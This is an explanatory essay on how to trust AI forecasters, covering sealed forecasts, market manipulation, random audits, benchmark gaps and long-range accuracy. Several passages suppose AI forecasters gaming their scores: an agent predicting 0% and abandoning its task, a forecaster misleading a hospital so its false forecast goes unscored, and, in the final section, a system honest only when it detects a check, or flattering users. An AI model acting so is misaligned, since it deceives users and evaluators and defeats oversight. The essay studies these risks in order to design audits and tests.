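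People can also react to a prediction without seeing it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes, one containing $1 and the other either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both or only the second. The researchers told some of them that an AI had put the $3 in the second box only if it predicted they would take that box alone. Of these participants, 45% gave up the certain dollar, compared with about 15% of those told that a random generator had filled the box. A sealed forecast doesn't normally determine anyone's pay, so its mere existence would probably have less effect.

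In a later study by Naito and Shirado, the supposed AI made the same prediction about each person for five rounds, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Much of the rise could be due to ordinary learning. When the AI always predicted that someone would take both boxes, that person found the second box empty every time, so they had good reason to take the dollar. Even so, the predictions became more accurate because they determined what people were paid, although people couldn't see them when they chose.

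The counterfactual oracle design also assumes that the system's only goal is a good score. If it has another goal, such as getting a certain candidate elected, it has little reason to be honest when few of its answers are scored. If 1% of answers are hidden and scored, people read the other 99%, and a lie puts the system's score at risk only once in 100 times. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such goals from developing by never letting the effects of a model's published predictions influence its training. This rules out even choosing between versions of a model by how accurate their published predictions turned out to be. They argue that a model trained this way is unlikely to be dangerous, provided that training doesn't favour dangerous models by accident. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest model.

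### Direct action by the forecaster or its owner

A forecaster can also change an outcome by acting on it directly or betting on it. The table compares three remedies.

| How the forecaster gains | Sealing the forecast | Banning action | Choosing the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers act on the published forecast | Works until the forecast is opened | Little help | Works if readers can't affect the event |
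| The AI or its owner acts directly | No help | Works if someone can enforce it | Works if neither can affect the event |
| Someone bets on the same question | Little help | Works if it covers bets and related trades | Works if the result is expensive to move |

Suppose a company asks an AI agent how likely it is to finish a task by Friday. If the agent has a 70% chance of finishing when it tries, an honest answer of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. It could instead answer 0%, stop working and get a perfect score of 0. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) found that a strictly proper scoring rule can lead people to make predictions about their own actions that they then fulfil. This is useful for getting people to keep to a plan, but their scores are weak evidence of how well they can forecast anything else.

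Sealing a forecast can make it harder to stop the forecaster from acting directly to bring about the predicted outcome. If a forecaster publicly gives a website a 99% chance of failing tomorrow, its owners can take precautions and ask why the forecaster is so sure. They don't get that warning if the forecast is sealed.

A ban on acting to affect the predicted event is easiest to enforce on an AI that can only read web pages and return a number. An AI that can send messages, buy shares or hire people has many more ways to affect the event. Restricting the AI also doesn't restrict its developer or owner, so a registration should state what they stand to gain from each outcome and what power they have over it.

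No ban is needed if the questions are chosen so that nobody involved can influence the outcome. An earthquake is a better test than the release date of the developer's own product. The drawback is that people often want forecasts because they can do something about the event.

A conditional forecast can help with such events. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could give one probability with social distancing and another without it. Both can be accurate, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. But the forecaster may try to influence that decision. Suppose a hospital must choose between an old treatment that works 10% of the time and a new one that works 60% of the time. An honest forecast leads the hospital to choose the new one, for an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster falsely says that the new treatment never works, the hospital uses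 the old one. The false forecast is then never scored, and the forecaster gets a better expected score of 0.09.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition can remove this incentive. The hospital asks several forecasters and scores them against one another, so one forecaster's score can rise only if another's falls. An easier question then gives none of them an advantage. This protection would fail if the forecasters colluded.

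### Bets on the same question

A bet can give someone a reason to change the outcome even if they never publish a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warned that a company's internal betting market on whether a product will be released may reward sabotage. Candidates can do this in election markets by losing on purpose. In April 2026, Kalshi banned and fined several candidates for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Sealing forecasts would not have affected these bets.

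The best evidence of bettors changing outcomes comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period higher than it began. A trader can buy a contract and trade enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to move the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the contracts launched, net orders on the exchange Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the traders were not reacting to real news.

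Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading. When that trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. They also identified 821 accounts as probable manipulators. These accounts made a total of $8.2 million in the unusual periods, but this is weaker evidence than the price reversals because the researchers chose the accounts partly for making money in those periods.

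Polymarket largely solved the problem by changing the price used to settle the contracts. In August 2026 it began using an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation have mostly disappeared. Fifteen-minute contracts had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule.

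A forecaster can also use bets to improve its score without changing the event. Foresight Arena compares each forecast with Polymarket's price at the deadline. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and the market price is 50%. An operator who seals a forecast of 50% and then pushes the price down to 40% just before the deadline gains an expected edge of 0.01. The organisers could make this more expensive by using the average price over several hours. Polymarket now uses a one-minute average for its Bitcoin contracts.

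## From a verified record to answers nobody has checked

A July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten describes asking AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One company's system gave a 7% chance, another's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will be able to grade these answers for 14 years. The three forecasters may also have read the same articles, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Anyone who uses these estimates today is relying mainly on how well such forecasters have done on other questions.

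### Five premises

Getting from a good record to trust in an unchecked answer takes five premises:

1. The record contains every answer the system gave, with the correct grades.
2. The graded questions are typical of all the questions that somebody could check.
3. The uncheckable questions are similar enough to the checkable ones for the system to do about as well on them.
4. The system answering now is the one that earned the record.
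5. The system doesn't answer differently when it can tell that no check will come.

Pre-registration directly supports the claim that the record is complete. It also partly supports the claim that the system is the same, because the registration names a version, and a cryptographic proof can tie each answer to that version. But developers keep updating their systems. The Forecasting Research Institute described Cassi's forecaster in January, and by July Cassi had improved how the forecaster gathers and organises information. The changes probably helped, but forecasts made before them are evidence about an older system. Starting a new record after every update would solve this, but few versions would stay in use long enough to accumulate one.

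Pre-registration doesn't help with the other three premises. A developer could register every forecast its system makes about share prices and have an honest, complete record that is almost no help in judging how well the system forecasts wars.

### Auditing answers that are expensive to check

Some answers go unchecked only because checking them costs too much. Suppose an AI judges whether the main calculation in each of 10,000 scientific papers is correct, and a specialist needs a day to check one verdict. Checking them all would take one person about 40 years. A random audit is much cheaper:

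1. The developer fixes all 10,000 verdicts, for example by publishing a single hash of the numbered list.
2. A public random draw then picks the sample. The two sides could agree beforehand to use a national lottery on a certain date, and a published program that turns the winning numbers into a list of verdicts to check.
3. Specialists check those papers without seeing the AI's verdicts.
4. The developer opens the sampled verdicts, and the auditor counts the errors. A verdict that the developer fails to open counts as wrong.

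If a share e of the verdicts is wrong, the chance that n random checks miss every error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, 59 checks would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). So if the auditor finds none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the verdicts are wrong. These checks would take one specialist about three months. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the list, so 59 would also be enough for a million verdicts.

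Ruling out an error rate as low as 1% takes 299 checks, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Even if all 59 sampled verdicts are correct, hundreds of the 10,000 could be wrong. If three of the 59 were wrong, the auditor could be confident only that the overall error rate was below about 13%.

The verdicts must be fixed before the sample is known, because a developer who already knew the sample could pay experts to correct only the 59 verdicts in it. A developer who drew the sample in private could also keep redrawing until it contained no errors, which would take about 20 attempts on average if 5% of the verdicts were wrong.

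A random sample can also miss a small group of important answers. If 50 of the 10,000 papers are about drug doses, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 59 will include none of them. The auditor can prevent this by checking all 50 separately.

When answers can be checked, auditing a random sample removes two of the argument's assumptions. Chance picks the sample, so it is typical of the list, and nobody knows which answers will be sampled until all of them are fixed, so a system can't take extra care over those.

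### When some answers can never be checked

Now suppose the data for 2,000 of the papers is lost, so nobody can redo the calculations. A random sample of 59 will include about 12 of these papers. If the auditor replaces them with papers that still have data, the audit covers only the other 8,000.

The overall error rate is

0.8 × (error rate with data) + 0.2 × (error rate without data).

A clean audit puts the first error rate below 5%, but the second could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 24% (0.04 + 0.20). Further checks would reduce only the 0.04, so even if specialists checked all 8,000 papers and found no mistakes, up to 20% of the full list could still be wrong.

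To narrow that range, the auditor has to assume something about how the two groups of papers differ. They probably do differ, because authors who lose their data may make more mistakes in their calculations, and the AI had less information when it judged their papers.

The auditor could count every uncheckable verdict as an error. This rule would stop the developer from claiming more than it can demonstrate, but a perfect system would have an error rate of 20%. The rule would also encourage the developer to leave out hard cases that readers might most want help with.

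### The questions that benchmarks ask

Whether skill carries over to other questions depends partly on which questions are in the record. Paleka and colleagues point out that half of ForecastBench's 2024 question bank (3,220 of 6,402) came from a single database of armed conflicts. Of the 914 Polymarket questions, 468 were about sports. ForecastBench reduces this imbalance by drawing equal numbers from each source, but this doesn't add variety within a source, because the dataset questions follow only a few templates.

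Accuracy can vary a lot between topics. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 25 questions on each of six topics. Without access to news, GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitics questions, 56% of the finance questions and 52% of the sports questions. The samples are small, and the geopolitics questions may have been easier, for example if most were about dramatic events that didn't happen. The effect of giving the models news articles also varied by topic. GPT-4.1 improved from 40% to 68% on finance but fell from 64% to 44% on entertainment.

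Specialist work may differ even more from what benchmarks test. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), a paper on predicting whether company takeovers will go through, argues that mixed sets of general questions leave out the data and tools specialists use, and so risk making AI forecasters look readier for this work than they are. Good Judgment adds that no benchmark tests whether a system can work out which questions are worth asking.

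### Accuracy further ahead

Most graded forecasts cover weeks or months, while many important decisions depend on what will happen in ten or twenty years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem. It suggests forecasting contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to find early signs of what will happen later.

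Simulated worlds offer quicker evidence. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities and fight wars. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later events, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would pass a certain level. The researchers then let the game continue. Nine leading models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. For events 210 turns ahead, their average was 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They had understood the reports, because they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself.

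Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) also found a more serious problem with choosing a forecaster by its short-range results. Their paper, *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared 28 models' general ability with their accuracy in forecasting quantities in the game, such as population. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. At long range, the more capable models tended to do worse. Scores on yes-or-no questions about the same games didn't show this pattern.

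Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to growth that speeds up and then suddenly stops. More capable models detect the trend sooner and extend it too far. The same pattern appeared in American measles figures from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

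A larger study in November, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, found no such reversal in Freeciv. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, and the more capable ones forecast quantities better at every distance. The two studies used different models and questions, and the later one compared forecasts with 1,000 replays of each game instead of a single continuation, so it isn't clear why they disagree. In both, accuracy got much worse with distance. In the November study, no model matched a simple rule that assumed each quantity would change as much as it had in other games.

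The usual mistake in November was also in the other direction, with forecasts too low. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, models named a level that they gave the outcome a 25% chance of exceeding, and outcomes exceeded it about 56% of the time. Both findings can be true if most long-range forecasts are somewhat too low and a few are far too high, because a few very large errors can dominate an average.

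The best forecaster overall may not be the best at long range. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a model trained for the task had the highest overall score, but GLM-5.3 did better on long-range forecasts, scoring 57.4 to the trained model's 52.3. On short-range forecasts, the trained model scored 56.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 48.9.

### Asking "what if"

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander argues that the next task is to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, starting with conditional and causal ones. For example, "How likely is a weak economy if the Democrats win the election?" is a conditional question, while "Would a Democratic win weaken the economy?" is a causal one. The answers can differ because a bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election.

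FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the example of a pause imposed by Congress. Claude Opus 5 forecast 62%, reasoning that Congress would act so drastically only after some shock, which would itself do damage. FutureSearch considers this a sound answer to the conditional question but worse than useless to somebody deciding whether to support a pause, because it doesn't estimate the effect of the pause itself.

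Even if a forecaster has a perfect record on conditional questions, its answers to causal questions can't be graded, because history happens only once. Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by holding other factors fixed, such as whether the economy was already weak. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to forecast, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but not of any study of how well it works.

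Researchers can grade both kinds of question in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, because they can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it. Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about a game's future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact made a real difference, the forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. A rule that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games had about half the models' average error.

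The models did better with a simulated epidemic. The researchers described a vaccine and asked how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received it. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, which used only information the models also had.

Rare events matter for many uncheckable questions, such as those about catastrophes. In a city-building game, the researchers picked events whose true chance averaged 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The choice of events explains part of the gap, because a sensible forecaster with incomplete information will overestimate, on average, the chance of events picked because their true chance was low.

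These experiments may underestimate what the models can do. Lee and colleagues ran most of the models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the written reports left out some of what determined how each game would continue. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that they expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually and that AI is still worse at it than top superforecasters. They expect to have a better measure within a few months.

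### The case for broad skill

A system that forecasts well on thousands of new questions about elections, prices, wars and sport can't have memorised the answers. It has to find evidence, work out how often similar things have happened and judge what is different this time. It can do the same for a question that nobody will grade. Many questions can't be checked for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, such as a lost file or a study that would cost too much.

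A narrow test can still measure a broad skill. Paleka and colleagues mention ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes a great many dog breeds but still teaches models visual features useful for other images. In 2025 they saw little evidence that forecasting tests work the same way, but the simulated worlds now provide some. Model rankings in the November simulations correlated at 0.90 with rankings on Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena, though only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench. Much of this agreement may reflect general ability, because once Lee and colleagues controlled for that, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. General ability is useful on unfamiliar questions too, so this need not matter to someone choosing which model to use.

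But models can keep the same ranking across domains even when their accuracy changes. The best model in Freeciv may well be the best at forecasting elections, but it did worse in Freeciv than a simple rule.

Human doubts about whether AI skill would carry over have also had a mixed record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters think AI does well where data is plentiful and struggles with geopolitical judgment. It cited the superforecasters' large lead on market questions as evidence, but within months an AI system had passed them on those questions. That weakens the argument, although market questions are still short-range and checkable.

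The Astral Codex Ten post says it is foolish to doubt AI forecasters on the kinds of question they have been tested on, but is less sure about long-term or "truly weird" events. Its author asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was too different from those the systems had done well on, and admitted that this was "a bad look". One of the author's reasons was that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI.

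That reason is weaker than it sounds, because the treaty depends on politics as well as technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 set of predictions. The technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to agents and the cost of training runs, but the political and cultural ones, such as the internet splitting along ideological lines, mostly didn't. This is one forecaster's record, and Nardo sorted the predictions already knowing the results. Still, it is an example of skill in one area failing to carry over to a neighbouring one. People who discount the AI systems on the treaty should also discount their own side's experts.

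### A system that can tell which answers count

Even a broadly skilled system might not use its skill on every question. It could answer carefully when somebody will grade the answer, and otherwise give whatever answer served another aim. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the official emissions test and fully controlled the exhaust only during it.

An AI forecaster could easily recognise a test, because a good pre-registered question has a deadline and a named source, which show that the answer can be checked. A question about how immigration will change Western society over many decades has no such deadline or source.

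A longer record wouldn't help rule out a system that is honest only on checkable questions. Suppose a buyer initially gives a 90% chance that a system is skilled and always honest, a 9% chance that it is unskilled, and a 1% chance that it is skilled but honest only on checkable questions. A long, excellent record all but rules out the unskilled system. The other two would produce the same record, however long it was, so the odds between them stay at 90 to 1, and the chance that the buyer has the selectively honest system rises from 1% to 1.1%.

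The buyer's 1% must come from something other than the record, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the system. If training rewards accuracy on questions with known answers and user approval on the rest, a system may learn, without any plan to deceive, to be accurate on the first kind and agreeable on the second. The Astral Codex Ten post criticises current chatbots for, at their worst, working out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeating it.

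Buyers can test a system for flattery and inconsistency without knowing the right answer. They can ask the same question as a supporter of a policy and then as an opponent, and see whether the forecast changes. They can also check that the system's probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Failing either test shows that a system is unreliable, but a system that passes both may still be consistently wrong or biased towards its developer's interests.

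A stronger test uses questions that look uncheckable but have a hidden answer. An online shop could ask what would have happened to its sales if it had raised prices last spring, without mentioning that it did raise them in a randomly chosen half of its regions. If the shop mixes such questions with ones that nobody can grade, and the system can't tell them apart, the system can't single out the ungradable ones to answer differently. The graded answers are then fair evidence about the similar ungraded ones. This works only where somebody could plausibly have the answer. Nobody has one for the effects of immigration in 2080, so a capable system would recognize that a question about them can't be graded yet.
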